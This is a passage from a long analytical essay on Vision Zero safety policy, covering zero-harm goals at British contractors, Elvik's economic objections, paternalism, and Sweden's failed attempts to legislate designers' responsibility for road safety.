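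Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty tried to measure the overall effect in 2017 and reported a "zero paradox". They sorted the 20 largest British contractors by what their websites said about safety. Nine appeared to have adopted some form of zero goal, and eleven did not. From 2011–12 to 2014–15, the nine had four deaths and 214 major injuries, while the eleven had no deaths and 135 major injuries. Per billion pounds of turnover, the companies with a zero goal had 7 deaths or major injuries and the others had 6.

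The difference is too small to be strong evidence. Judging from these rounded rates, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If all the companies were equally dangerous for their size, all four deaths would still fall among the nine about one time in nine. Turnover is also only a rough substitute for hours worked on site.

Neucom, an accident-investigation firm, raised a different problem in *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020): a company's website does not show what happens on its building sites. One contractor's safety director had called his company's zero harm programme "window dressing for clients". According to Neucom, three of the four deaths occurred at Laing O'Rourke. The company's board had signed up to the "Mission Zero" programme, but court cases after the deaths exposed basic failures in its safety management.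 Neucom would therefore move Laing O'Rourke to the group without a zero goal, which would then have three deaths, leaving one among the companies with a zero goal.

This correction is itself flawed, because if a company stops counting as a zero company once its accidents reveal bad management, zero companies will look safe whatever effect the zero goal has. The Laing O'Rourke case also supports Marriott's point about counting. John Green, who worked for the company, said the sites where people died had been "performing well on safety" and had not been the ones causing most concern.

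Later publications have not settled the matter. Stockwell, Kayes and Thomas (2022), in *Patient safety*, discuss unintended consequences of zero harm goals in health care and recommend goals for learning and resilience instead, but their article is a commentary, not a trial. Blanco-Juárez and Buele (2025), in *Industrial Safety Strategies Supporting the Zero Accident Vision in High-Risk Organizations*, reviewed 11 of the 232 records they found in five databases. They report notable falls in incident rates where companies applied the recommended strategies, but they excluded studies without measurable signs of success, which may have favoured programmes that worked. Their type of review also does not grade the quality of the evidence.

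The evidence for zero goals at work has similar gaps. Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of commitment, communication, culture and learning*, surveyed 8,819 managers and workers in 27 European companies, but all 27 had adopted a zero accident vision, so there was no comparison group. ISSA, the international association of social security bodies, promotes Vision Zero at work. According to its *Enhancing occupational safety, health and well-being through Vision Zero and prevention*, accidents have declined in companies active in Finland's Vision Zero Forum, and these companies prevent accidents better than others. But companies choose whether to join, and those that already take safety seriously are probably the most likely to do so.

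### Why roads differ from building sites

Defenders of Vision Zero can reply that the policy allows for human mistakes and does not tie rewards to the number of deaths. Both points are largely true, but they do not fully answer the criticism.

Vision Zero's goal allows for crashes and minor injuries, so a driver who drifts into a median barrier without being seriously hurt has not violated it. Workplace programmes are less consistent about this. OSHwiki's *Zero Accident Vision*, an article on the EU workplace safety agency's website, accepts that people tend to make errors and says those errors should not injure anyone. But it also describes a vision in which all accidents are preventable and companies allow none. A worker who drops a hammer without hitting anyone has met the first standard but may have broken the second, and so has a reason not to report it.

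Bevan and Hood found in 2006 that managers in England's health service manipulated their results under a system of targets with rewards and punishments. Sweden does not run its road safety work that way. Swedish politicians often treat a missed policy goal as a reason to add money, so an agency that hid deaths would weaken its own case for a larger budget.

Road deaths are also hard to hide because police, doctors and relatives know about them, and none of these people lose a bonus if the number rises. Serious injuries are easier to miscount, so the reply is weaker for injuries.

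It does little to answer Long's point about motivation, because people can become discouraged even if their pay doesn't depend on results. The Swedish interviews show that politicians can think a goal both unrealistic and important, but not how hard they work for it. Still, zero looks less hopeless to an engineer than to a minister, because a junction the engineer rebuilds can go for decades without a death, even if the country never goes a year without one.

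An attainable target can discourage people too. In Nelson's imaginary company of 100 employees, a target of two serious injuries a year seemed to permit two. If two people got hurt by March, the other 98 could only expect to miss the target during the rest of the year. If nobody got hurt by December, a careless manager could think two injuries were still allowed. A goal of zero never allows any. This is the best practical argument for zero, but Nelson's company is a thought experiment, and he did not show that employees reason this way.

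### The objection of vagueness

In 2000 Lind and Schmidt criticised the Swedish strategy as vague and hard to relate to, especially for people in regional and local government, because nobody had turned it into concrete targets and measures. Zero is an exact number, so the vagueness they criticised was in the date for reaching it, the division of work and what to do when safety conflicts with something else.

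The Norwegian researchers Elvebakk and Steiro found the same difficulty when they interviewed politicians, road officials, police and voluntary organisations about Norway's version of Vision Zero, in a study published in 2009. Some interviewees were concerned with ethics and others with particular measures, and there had been little public debate to connect the two. The researchers concluded that those involved were "relatively free to construct their own interpretation" and did not share a single vision.

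Langeland, who studied Norwegian policy documents in the same year, explained why this may suit everyone. As long as the vision stays abstract, all the bodies involved can support it. When an agency proposes to lower the speed limit on a particular road, people who would lose time object, and the proposal becomes harder to carry out. Politicians who leave the vision abstract also leave these conflicts to the agencies, which may settle them in different ways.

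Sweden's 1997 vote fits this account, since the parties agreed on zero and argued about what would follow. A bill that named the roads where traffic would be slowed would probably have been harder to pass. Vagueness may have helped the policy win support, but it left the difficult decisions for later.

Interim targets have since given Vision Zero deadlines, but they do not make clear which authority should do what. Värnild, Johansson and Tillgren point out in *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden as Reflected in Plans* that the target is not broken down by authority, although regional plans determine many of the investments that should help to meet it.

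Dividing the national target for deaths among regions would not work well. If Sweden's 21 regions shared the 2030 target of 133 deaths equally, each would have about six, and chance alone could move a region's number anywhere between two and eleven from one year to the next. A region could therefore meet or miss its share regardless of how well it had worked. It would make more sense for the government to set each region a length of median barrier to build, since meeting that target depends on the region's own work.

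A region with a fixed budget has to choose between a barrier and a faster road. Since 2009, Sweden's overall transport goal has had two goals under it, one that includes Vision Zero and one for accessibility. Neither the goal of zero deaths nor the date in an interim target determines how much travel time or money a region should give up to prevent a death.

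## Whether lives on the road may be traded for other benefits

Vision Zero's founders held that a region choosing between a barrier and a faster road must put safety first. In a 1999 conference paper, Tingvall and Narelle Haworth, a colleague at Monash University in Melbourne, set out ethical rules for system designers, including that "life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". The only issue they did not rank below safety was environmental harm to health. Under their rules, the authority first works out the speed at which people would survive a crash on a given road, and traffic moves at that speed. Anyone who wants to drive faster has to pay for a safer road first.

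Tingvall's 1997 rule requires the authorities to take every opportunity to save lives, except where a more cost-effective action would be just as safe. So if a steel-wire barrier and a concrete one would each prevent ten deaths, the authority may buy the cheaper one, but it may not refuse both because they are expensive. It is less clear whether it may choose a measure that prevents nine deaths for half the price and spend the rest on another road, where it prevents nine more. The rule seems to forbid this if it applies to each road separately, but practically requires it if it applies to the whole network.

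### Three ways to read the claim

A government that accepts the ethical claim might give safety absolute priority, so that no amount of any other good could justify one more death. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover called this the "no trade-off" view of human life. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and road safety policy*, found this view in Vision Zero and repeated Glover's objection that anyone who holds it must prefer a piece of life-saving equipment to any amount of better housing or schooling.

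A milder reading is that the government may compromise for lack of money but may never call the result optimal.

The claim could also be read as a refusal to put a price on life. Officials would then never convert a death into kronor and weigh it against minutes of travel time, though they could still compare how many deaths each measure prevents for the same money. *How to trade safety against cost, time and other impacts* (2019) gives this reading some support. It argues that valuation studies have not produced credible monetary values of life and limb, so cost-benefit analysis cannot show when the balance between safety and other goals is right.

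But an authority that refuses to put a price on preventing a death can still imply one through its decisions. Suppose the barrier on the invented country road would cost 200 million kronor, or 21 million for each death prevented. If the authority has the money but decides that the barrier is not worth it, it has valued preventing a death at less than 21 million kronor.

### Elvik's argument that zero could cost lives

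The most serious economic objection came in Rune Elvik's 1999 paper *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?*, which drew two uncomfortable conclusions from the goal of eliminating road deaths. One is that if the goal is justified because society should have as few deaths as possible, society should also run a "survival lottery", killing randomly chosen people for their organs, at least while there are too few organs for transplants.

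Defenders of Vision Zero can easily reject this. A road authority that believes it must not run a system that kills its users need not believe that society should minimise deaths by any means. Surgeons similarly try to save every patient but do not kill healthy people to do it.

The other conclusion is harder to dismiss. It rests on four steps:

- Eliminating nearly all deaths from one cause is very expensive.
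- If the measures cost more than they are worth, people's incomes fall.
- Lower incomes raise mortality.
- The extra deaths elsewhere may therefore outnumber the deaths prevented on the roads.

Elvik quantified this for Norway, which had about 300 road deaths a year. He estimated that a hypothetical Vision Zero programme he designed would reduce them to about 90, preventing 210. From Norwegian data on income and mortality, he also estimated that one additional death occurs for every 25 to 317 million Norwegian kroner of lost income. At 25 million kroner per death, the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year through lost income, a net increase of 1,145.

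These figures imply a yearly income loss of about 34 billion kroner. If Elvik had used his highest figure for lost income per additional death, that loss would cause about 107 deaths, and the programme would save about 103 lives a year on balance. The deaths caused would equal the deaths prevented at about 161 million kroner per additional death, well inside his range. He concluded only that nobody could rule out a net loss of life. Elvebakk stated the argument more firmly, writing that he "has shown" that preventing all serious accidents would probably raise mortality in other fields.

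Tingvall accepted that the economists' arguments would be valid if their facts were right, but he disputed the assumption that each additional life costs more to save. He wrote that Sweden had to invest three billion kronor to save one life a year in 1995, but only 300 million five years later. If the investments last thirty years, the cost per death prevented fell from 100 million kronor to 10 million.

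This large fall shows that an estimate based on today's methods can soon be out of date. But it doesn't show what preventing the last deaths would cost, and Elvik's programme still left 90 deaths a year. At 10 million kronor per death prevented, the new investments would also have passed the Swedish cost-benefit test of the 1990s, which valued preventing a death at 12.9 million, so an economist and a supporter of Vision Zero could both have recommended them.

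Another weakness of the income argument is that the cost of a safety measure does not always reduce people's incomes. A lower speed limit mainly makes trips longer, and a driver who arrives five minutes later does not necessarily have less money for food or medicine. Building a barrier does use labour and materials that could have produced something else, but it makes society poorer only to the extent that its cost exceeds its benefit. The income argument therefore does not apply to measures whose benefits at least equal their costs.

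Elvik acknowledged that no study of income and mortality fully met the usual criteria for showing causation, though he thought the evidence, on balance, supported it. Illness can lower income, just as low income can cause illness, and education may affect both. The effect also depends on who pays, since a tax on people with money to spare would probably cause fewer deaths than the same sum taken from people who struggle to pay for heating.

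Even with these weaknesses, the argument counts against giving road safety absolute priority, because a government that would spend any amount to prevent road deaths cannot assume that it is saving lives overall. The argument is much weaker against a government that stops when the money runs out and says the work is unfinished.

### How much safety cost-benefit analysis would buy

In a later paper, *How would setting policy priorities according to cost-benefit analyses affect the provision*, Elvik (2003) drew on studies of how efficient road safety policy was in Norway and Sweden. He compared continuing the two governments' current policies from 2002 to 2011 with setting priorities strictly by cost-benefit analysis over the same period.

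Current policies would probably prevent only 10% to 15% of road deaths, whereas measures whose benefits exceed their costs could prevent 50% to 60%. The European Commission's *Cost benefit analysis* (2021) similarly estimates that such measures could prevent about 50% of road deaths in these two countries, and that similar reductions are likely to be possible in many others.

Elvik found that both governments could pay for all the cost-effective measures within their existing budgets if they stopped paying for inefficient ones, but other obstacles remained. The European Union passed nearly all safety standards for new cars, so the governments could not set them on their own. Some measures were worthwhile for society but not for the individual road users who would have to bear the cost. Governments also gave priority to other goals, especially regional development, so a road could get money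 because it served a remote district.

Elvik's two studies suggest that the economic objection applies to a fairly small share of the deaths that could be prevented. His hypothetical programme of 1999 would have prevented 210 deaths a year, and cost-effective measures might have prevented 150 to 180 of them without making the country poorer. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different sets of measures and different years. Still, a government that consistently followed cost-benefit analysis would have done far more for safety than either country was doing.

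Cost-benefit analysis is also less exact than its formula suggests. Elvik has since pointed out that analysts can give only a range for the point where further spending stops paying for itself, because they know the costs and benefits too imprecisely and know too little about how the measures affect one another. The European Commission adds that governments will never be able to base road safety policy fully on such analyses.

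### A budget for three measures

An invented example shows where the two approaches differ. A government has 100 million kronor and three proposals, each costing the whole sum: median barriers on a dangerous road, a bypass that would prevent fewer deaths but shorten many journeys, and a hospital screening programme. The calculation again values a death at 12.9 million kronor and leaves out injuries and interest.

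| Measure | Deaths prevented | Value of preventing them | Value of time saved | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median barriers | 8 | 103 million | None | 103 million |
| Bypass | 3 | 39 million | 150 million | 189 million |
| Screening | 20 | 258 million | None | 258 million |

Under cost-benefit analysis, the government would choose the screening. If the money were reserved for roads, it would build the bypass, even though five more people would die than if it built the barriers. Under Vision Zero, a road authority would build the barriers, because it may not trade those five lives for shorter journeys.

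A government that wanted to save as many lives as possible, without putting a price on any of them, would also side with the economist over the road authority and choose the screening, because spending the money on the barriers would prevent 12 fewer deaths. This is a simpler form of Elvik's objection, since it depends only on the same money not being available twice and doesn't require a link between income and mortality.

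The result depends on whether the government counts deaths or years of life. If each patient gains five years and each person saved on the road gains forty, the screening adds 100 years and the barriers add 320, so counting years puts the barriers first. An official has to make this choice even without putting a price on a life.

In practice, the two approaches lead to the same choice more often than their principles suggest. If the time saved by the bypass were worth less than about 64 million kronor, an economist would choose the barriers too. With 200 million to spend on roads, both sides would build the barriers and the bypass, unless someone had a safer project for the second 100 million. They would disagree again about another project that cost 100 million and prevented five deaths. The economist would reject it because its benefit is only 65 million, while the supporter of Vision Zero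 would keep it on the list of projects to build.

Sweden has faced a choice of this kind over alcohol interlocks, which measure the alcohol in a driver's breath and prevent the car from starting if there is too much. According to Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist's *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, a government commission found in 2006 that drink-drivers had caused accidents in 2004 that killed about 108 people and severely injured 1,450. The commission put the yearly material cost of these accidents at 1.5 billion kronor and the human cost at 5.5 billion. It estimated that interlocks in every Swedish car would cost 14 billion a year, or about 3,000 kronor per car, with the inconvenience of using them making up a third of that.

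Even if interlocks prevented all these accidents, they would therefore cost twice as much as the benefits in this calculation. An economist who accepted the figures would reject interlocks, whereas Tingvall's rule would require them unless something cheaper worked equally well. The government had announced that all new cars would have interlocks as standard by 2012, but the next government withdrew the commitment. The road administration thought the commission had underestimated how quickly the technology would improve. The commission also expected health benefits that this calculation leaves out, for instance because doctors would discover alcoholism earlier.

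### Risks that people accept

Some critics reject the ethical claim itself, regardless of how much reaching zero deaths would cost. Richard Allsop, a professor of transport studies at University College London, argued in 2005 that people use the roads to meet social needs, obtain goods and live fuller lives, and that some risk of death in doing so is acceptable in principle. "Safety is for living," he wrote, "living is much more than just keeping safe." In *Vision Zero is flawed, but we should harness its spirit* (2016), he also warned that talk of eliminating road deaths could distract people from a more imminent threat to further reductions.

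Elvebakk compared driving with outdoor life in Norway. Some people die every year while skiing, fishing or swimming, yet few Norwegians call for regulation, because they see the risk as part of the activity. She also noted that 502 people in Norway killed themselves in 2003, while 280 died in road traffic. Hardly anyone would call so many suicides a good state of affairs, but that does not mean the state has acted unethically by failing to prevent them.

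Supporters of Vision Zero prefer to compare roads with workplaces and other forms of transport. Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* says it goes without saying that accidents should cause no deaths at work or on railways, ships and aircraft. The Norwegian Motorcycle Union objected to such comparisons in 1997. Airlines and railways are closed systems with trained staff and clear objectives, whereas almost anyone may use a road, for reasons of their own. Elvebakk concluded that people who compare roads with airlines have already assumed that the state should control roads similarly and that road users should give up some freedom in return.

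Defenders answer that hardly anyone wants the risk itself. A bungee jumper wants the thrill and would take the same jump with a safer cord. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Allsop, who held that people accept risk in return for something else. A jumper who keeps the old cord because the safer one costs ten times as much has accepted some risk to save money.

A better reply is that many road users never made such a bargain. Robert Davis, who chairs the Road Danger Reduction Forum, a British campaign group, answered Allsop in 2016 that mountain bikers choose danger as part of the ride, whereas cyclists on ordinary roads face danger largely from drivers, whom they do not endanger to the same degree. *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* argues that road users in general are in most cases passive victims of whatever safety solutions the authorities have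 given them.

Elvebakk conceded much of this. Drivers differ in how much risk they tolerate, and a driver who accepts a high risk also imposes it on everyone nearby. Pedestrians and cyclists, who endanger others less, may have a stronger claim to protection. She suggested it might be more important to save people who have no choice about the risk, such as children playing near home and people in regions without other transport.

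The argument that road users have accepted the risk is therefore strongest for an adult who speeds alone on an empty road, and very weak for a child on a pavement. Most road users fall in between. A commuter who could take the bus but drives to save half an hour has accepted some risk, while a neighbour with no bus had little choice. But even the commuter could choose only between the bus and the road as the authority built it, and had no option to drive the same route on a road with a barrier.

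Davis also made a point that supports Allsop's remark about living. Parents keep their children indoors because of traffic, and people who would like to cycle are too frightened to start. Road deaths fall when they stay off the roads, but Davis did not think anyone should call this progress. A government that counted only deaths would overlook that children go out less and fewer people cycle.

### Protecting others and protecting oneself

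The complaint that Vision Zero is paternalistic combines two different objections. Paternalism means restricting people's choices against their will for their own good. A simple test of whether a measure is paternalistic is to ignore the benefit to the people whose choices it restricts and ask whether the remaining reasons would justify it.

Speed limits and alcohol interlocks pass this test. A speeding or drunk driver can kill a pedestrian, a passenger or someone in another car, which is a reason to intervene regardless of the risk to the driver. Critics and researchers often overlook the distinction. For example, *Vision zero values and traffic safety in three countries* (Nævestad, Laiou and colleagues, 2022) lists speed limits alongside seat belt and helmet laws as examples of "increased paternalism and restricted freedom", although the freedom that speed limits restrict is mainly the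 freedom to endanger others.

In 2015 Elvebakk raised a better objection to interlocks: they remove the driver's choice to drive drunk, whereas a law only adds the risk of punishment. She called this a higher level of paternalism only insofar as interlocks are meant to protect the driver. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist thought the objection had "only limited bite", because interlocks also protect everyone else. They also took the privacy of sober and drunk drivers seriously, but pointed out that an interlock need not store failed attempts to start the car.

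Sober drivers also endanger others, so danger to others does not settle how strict the rules should be. The American philosopher Douglas Husak argued in 1994 that imprisonment is too harsh for most drink-driving. He cited studies in which a driver with one gram of alcohol per litre of blood was three to seven times as likely to cause an accident as a sober one. Because the chance of dying on a five-mile drive is about one in ten million, he considered even a tenfold increase negligible. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist replied that a sixfold increase in a small risk of death may well be unacceptable, and that if sober driving is nearly as dangerous, this could be a reason to object to it too. The state still has to decide how much risk one person may impose on another to get somewhere.

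Seat belts and helmets are different because they mainly protect the person who wears them. When the Washington state legislature debated compulsory seat belts in 1985, Senator Kent Pullen granted that they would save lives but opposed the law because freedom was "more important than life itself". His objection to paternalism is coherent. A government can answer that an unbelted passenger may injure others in the car, or that taxpayers pay for the hospital care, but these reasons are weaker for an adult driving alone. The Scandinavian countries have accepted some paternalism on seat belts and helmets.

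Defenders go too far when they claim that hardly any Vision Zero measures are paternalistic. Tingvall and Haworth proposed alcohol interlocks, and also seat belt interlocks to guarantee that people wore their belts. They had a technical reason, since they based the speeds they considered safe on the assumption that everyone in the car wears a belt. But the aim is still largely to protect the wearer. Other measures, such as airbags and softer roadsides, protect people without requiring them to do anything, so they are hardly paternalistic.

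Public resistance does not follow the philosophers' distinction either. Airline passengers fasten their belts and builders wear hard hats without much protest, but drivers have fought speed limits and drink-driving laws, which protect other people. Much of the opposition to paternalism seems to come from drivers who want to keep driving as they like.

### Whether the critics attack a misreading

Defenders often reply that critics misrepresent Vision Zero and that it never meant safety outranks everything else at all times. Sweden's use of interim targets and its postponement of some barriers support this reply, as do some of the founders' explanations. One of their early ethical rules was that system designers must always apply the best-known solution. Tingvall later explained this as the most effective solution given the circumstances and the available resources, which allows for budget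 limits.

He has also proposed a "predefined acceptable risk" for roads like the one he describes for European railways, about one death per million people over a lifetime. By his estimate, the European Union would then have around five road deaths a year instead of 25,000, which is far fewer but still not zero.

The absolute wording that critics cite comes from Vision Zero's founders. Their first rule required system designers to do "everything in one's power" to prevent deaths and serious injuries, and Elvik cited it when he described the moral dilemma. Tingvall recalled that zero "would mean that safety would stand above all other factors" in transport policy. In the same chapter, he complained that governments still set speed limits partly to save time, which he called "exactly what is banned" under Vision Zero.

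Tingvall wanted to take such decisions away from politicians. He regarded speed limits as technical, like the maximum load on a bridge, and thought that democracy could not overrule physical laws. But engineers can use physics only to work out which collisions people are likely to survive, not to decide how much delay a parliament should accept to avoid the others. Somebody also has to choose the safety margin included in a bridge's load limit.

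The charge of misreading is therefore a fair defence of the policy that Swedish governments have followed, but it is unfair to critics who took the founders at their word. Most of Elvik's objection does not apply to the milder reading, but that reading is also less strict. A region with money for only one project has to build the barrier under the 1999 rule, whereas the milder reading allows it to build the faster road if it records the missing barrier as work still to be done.

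## Why designers rather than drivers carry the final responsibility

Recording a missing barrier as work to be done achieves little unless someone has a duty to do it. In its 1997 bill, the government gave that duty to the system designers because it was deeply dissatisfied that the law demanded care only from road users.

### The chain of responsibility

The bill described a chain with three links:

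- System designers always have the ultimate responsibility for the design, maintenance and use of the road system, and so for the level of safety in all of it.
- Road users must follow the rules and show respect, good judgement and responsibility.
- If road users fail to do so because they lack knowledge, ability or acceptance of the rules, or if people risk injury for other reasons, the designers must take further measures.

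The chain of responsibility therefore begins and ends with the designers, as Belin and Tillgren point out in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*. Suppose a town puts up a 30 km/h sign outside a school and most drivers pass it at 45. Under Vision Zero, the speeding shows that a sign is not enough, so the town has to narrow the street or build a hump, and try something else if that fails. On the older view, the town has done its part by putting up the sign, and the rest is a matter for the drivers and the police.

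The word "acceptance" makes the third link demanding because designers must respond even to drivers who knowingly break the limit. People usually think a deliberate offence is the offender's problem alone. Official material such as Trafikverket's short leaflet *Nollvisionen på två minuter* (2023) still includes the principle that designers have the ultimate responsibility.

The founders of Vision Zero went further than the bill. Under the fifth of their ethical rules, responsibility for every death "rests with the person responsible for the design of the system". Read literally, this leaves none for a drunk driver, which makes the bill's shared responsibility easier to defend. Tingvall later explained the rule as a call for mandatory crash investigations that look for defects in the system instead of a guilty person.

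### Blame and prevention

Requiring a road authority to act because a driver broke the law sounds unfair only if "responsible" means "to blame". In *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero*, Nihlén Fahlquist (2006) separated two meanings. People have backward-looking responsibility when they caused a harm and deserve blame for it, and forward-looking responsibility when they have to bring about a result, such as a safe junction, in which case we are likely to blame them if they fail. Vision Zero leaves individuals with their backward-looking responsibility and some of the forward-looking kind, and adds an explicit forward-looking responsibility for designers.

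If a speeding driver runs over a child on the way to school, a court can convict the driver, who must also drive more carefully in future. But the driver cannot stop other drivers from speeding at the same crossing. Only the town can install a traffic light or build an underpass there, so it has a duty to prevent further accidents even if nobody blames it for this one.

Giving one party more responsibility also does not reduce another's. If two drivers speed into a crossing, each fast enough to cause the crash alone, neither is only half to blame. Likewise, a driver's duty to stay sober is as strong on a road with a median barrier as on one without.

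People who run roads can find it hard to separate blame for a crash from responsibility for preventing another. Tingvall recalled a crash outside Stockholm in which five young people died. Their car had probably aquaplaned, and it hit the concrete foundation of a lamp post beside the busiest road in Sweden. He thought nobody could blame the road administration for the deaths, but that it should not install an identical foundation there. The regional director objected that leaving it out would mean indirectly accepting the blame, which would be traumatic for the staff. Fear of blame nearly led the administration to replace the foundation, but it dropped the plan.

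### One crash, several causes

Imagine a drunk driver loses control on a town street and kills a woman on the pavement. Almost anyone would say the cause was the decision to drive drunk. But the crash had other causes. The car had no alcohol interlock, so it started. The street allowed a lethal speed, and no barrier separated the traffic from the pavement. The driver may have been an alcoholic who never got treatment. Even the woman's choice of where to walk contributed, though nobody would call it the cause, because she did nothing wrong.

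When people name "the cause" of a crash, their choice depends partly on whom they blame. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compared using the phrase to pointing at someone and saying, "He's to blame!" Choosing a cause by blame makes sense for a court, but it works poorly for someone trying to prevent the next death, because the most blameworthy cause may be among the hardest to change. Legislators banned drunk driving long ago, but some people still do it. If carmakers fitted alcohol interlocks to all new cars, far fewer drunk people could start those cars.

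Medicine has a similar division of labour, because a disease can have more than one cause. A doctor treating a cholera patient looks for a bacterium, while an official trying to prevent the next outbreak looks for bad sanitation.

In 1978 two British psychologists, Howarth and Repetto-Wright, found that blame had distorted official accounts of accidents to child pedestrians. The police usually reported that the child "ran heedlessly into the road". The psychologists watched children crossing roads and found that they were typically well aware of the traffic and often afraid of it, but sometimes misjudged a car's speed. They concluded that drivers should carry at least as much responsibility as the children, because drivers had the greatest power to reduce these accidents.

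By the same reasoning, the people who design streets should carry even more responsibility. But Howarth and Repetto-Wright rejected bridges, underpasses and controlled crossings as the main solution. They thought these would cost too much and that relying on them implied nobody was at fault. They still assumed that whoever has to prevent an accident must also be to blame for it.

Roger Johansson, who helped Tingvall develop Vision Zero, accepted the traditional figure that 95% of crashes depend on human error. But in 2009 he added that, in the philosophy of Vision Zero, 95% of the solutions lie in changing roads, streets or vehicles, though this second figure is a slogan rather than a measurement.

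A driver can sometimes prevent a crash more easily than a designer can. On an empty country road, a driver can easily slow down, whereas a barrier costs millions. The case for giving designers the final responsibility is stronger over many crashes, because a rebuilt road protects everyone who uses it for decades, even when some of the drivers are tired, ill or drunk, while a careful driver makes only one car less dangerous.

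Workplace safety experts accepted long ago that designers carry the final responsibility. Since at least the 1970s, specialists in forklift accidents have looked for better designs rather than someone to blame. But a warehouse has one employer who controls the floor, the trucks and the working hours, while no single body has that much control over a road.

### Who the designers are

As Belin and Tillgren remark, the term "system designers" covers almost everyone except individual road users. If nearly everyone is responsible, each can wait for the others to act. Swedish policymakers therefore identified three groups as especially important: the bodies that run the roads, the car industry, and those that buy or sell transport.

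The Dutch road safety institute SWOV lists duties for each group. Employers, for instance, must give drivers enough time for deliveries and not tempt them to use their phones on the way. Where nobody has a clear duty, or where duties conflict with other interests, protecting vulnerable road users comes first, and the government in particular must make the traffic system forgiving for them. In Sweden, a series of government inquiries tried to turn the general principle into law.

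### The Swedish law that failed

Belin and Tillgren traced this attempt through official documents from 1997 to 2009. The government had promised an inquiry in the 1997 bill but appointed one only after a public row. In 1998 Brittmarie Utterström, chief executive of the road safety society NTF, attacked the Road Administration over a crash that killed two men, and the society held the agency guilty of causing death. The newspaper Expressen published highly critical articles through 1998 and 1999. The government responded with an eleven-point programme that included the inquiry. It also announced a review of how NTF used its public funding, which Belin and Tillgren interpret as a warning to the society.

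In April 2000, the inquiry published its report, *Ett gemensamt ansvar för trafiksäkerheten* ("A shared responsibility for road safety"), in SOU, the Swedish government's series of inquiry reports. The inquiry found that, despite the many traffic laws, designers' responsibility for preventing injuries was in principle unregulated. Rules for other modes of transport and for workplaces were much more developed. The inquiry proposed a law on the responsibility of all system designers, but parliament never passed it.

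The government did go ahead with the inquiry's proposal for an inspectorate. A second inquiry, in SOU's *En vägtrafikinspektion* (2002), concluded that the people who professionally design and manage the road system had been responsible for its safety since the 1997 vote, though this responsibility was often not set out in law. The Road Traffic Inspectorate opened in 2003 as an independent unit inside the Road Administration. It could analyse traffic conditions and talk to the authorities, but its work had no formal legal foundation. It still criticised many designers, including its parent agency, which it accused of lacking a safety culture. It closed in 2009, when the government created a Transport Agency for all modes of transport.

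Later inquiries asked for less than the first one had.

| Year | Proposal or decision | Who would have a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | First inquiry | All system designers |
| 2006 | Inquiry into a traffic inspectorate | As a first step, those who build and run public roads |
| 2008 | Inquiry into a transport agency | All bodies that run roads and streets, including municipalities |
| 2010 | Road Safety Act | State road authorities, on the trans-European road network |

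Sweden passed even the 2010 act only because of the EU. In November 2008 the EU adopted a directive on road safety management, which Sweden had opposed while it was being prepared. The directive applied to the trans-European network, which includes about 20% of Sweden's national roads but carries 62% of the traffic.

The Transport Agency wanted the Swedish law to cover everyone who runs a road, and the bodies that commented on its scope favoured going beyond the directive. But the Road Administration, which ran more roads than anyone else, replied that the cost estimates were too vague for it to take a position. The government then did only what the directive required, because it feared excessive costs and wanted to reduce regulation. On the roads the act covers, road authorities must work systematically and continuously to prevent serious injuries and deal with immediate risks first.

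Belin and Tillgren explain the failure with a theory by the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, who classified laws by who gains and who pays. While the proposed duty covered nearly everyone, its costs and benefits were both widely spread. The narrower, step-by-step proposals were easier to draft, but they made it clear that road authorities would pay. This made the law harder to pass, because the authorities could organise against it, whereas the people whose lives it might save did not know who they were. According to Wilson, such a reform needs a campaigner who can use a scandal to rouse the public, as Utterström had done in 1998. By the end of the period, nobody was doing so.

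The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Belin and Tillgren studied documents and did not interview the people who made the decisions. Belin was also close to the events. According to Tingvall, he had been secretary to two inquiries that proposed such rules. If the bodies consulted on the last proposal mostly wanted a broad law, the government's dislike of regulation may have mattered as much as any resistance from road authorities.

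Belin and Tillgren also consider a more favourable interpretation. They counted twelve initiatives in which the government tried to influence designers through information, evaluation or networks. In one, called OLA, the designers concerned with a safety problem meet, review the facts and say what each of them will do. The government also spent more on safety measures on national roads, and from February 2009 state agencies could buy only cars and car travel that met high safety and environmental standards.

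Belin (2012) calls such methods "less intrusive policy instruments" in *Public Road Safety Policy Change and Its Implementation*, the thesis that includes a version of the study. In *Responsibilization*, Hysing (2021) uses the title word for governments' attempts to get others to take responsibility voluntarily. If these methods work, Sweden may not need a law and a costly bureaucracy to enforce it, but Belin and Tillgren did not examine whether they do.

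### The law since 2010

In 2019 the EU extended the directive to motorways and other primary roads outside the trans-European network, and required member states to assess the safety of all these roads by 2024. The directive still does not cover ordinary city streets. Yet about half of Sweden's seriously injured road users are cyclists, and Värnild and colleagues note that most of them are hurt in urban areas, where municipalities are responsible for safety.

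Carmakers have to meet detailed safety standards. But once they deliver a car that meets them, the law and public opinion hold road users responsible for almost everything that happens afterwards, even if another safety feature could have prevented a death.

International rules also concentrate on the driver. Many countries base their traffic laws on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 13 requires drivers to always be able to stop within the distance they can see and short of any foreseeable obstruction. Tingvall considers this impossible to obey, especially since drivers must also avoid holding up traffic. He finds it even sadder that the convention contains no "road rules" for those who provide the road system.

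In the 1990s Tingvall and his colleagues thought a few ethical guidelines for providers would be enough, but by 2023 he had concluded they were not. He described providers as "more or less unregulated" and suggested a legal "duty of care" for everyone who supplies roads, vehicles or transport services. An existing international standard for managing road safety, ISO 39001, is voluntary.

Courts could enforce such a duty by punishing road authorities after fatal crashes, or inspectors could enforce it by ordering repairs to known hazards before anybody died. Punishment would give officials like the regional director in the lamp post case even more reason to deny that anything was wrong with the road. Inspectors would not need to prove that anyone was guilty. The wording of the 2010 act is closer to the second approach. There is no good evidence yet on whether either approach would reduce deaths.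 Railways and workplaces have enforceable duties and good safety records, but they differ from roads in many other ways.

### Duties without legal force

Most Swedish designers have therefore had to rely on their own sense of duty. McAndrews objected in 2013 that an ethical code depends on "the experts' self-regulation" and gives nobody any leverage over experts who ignore it.

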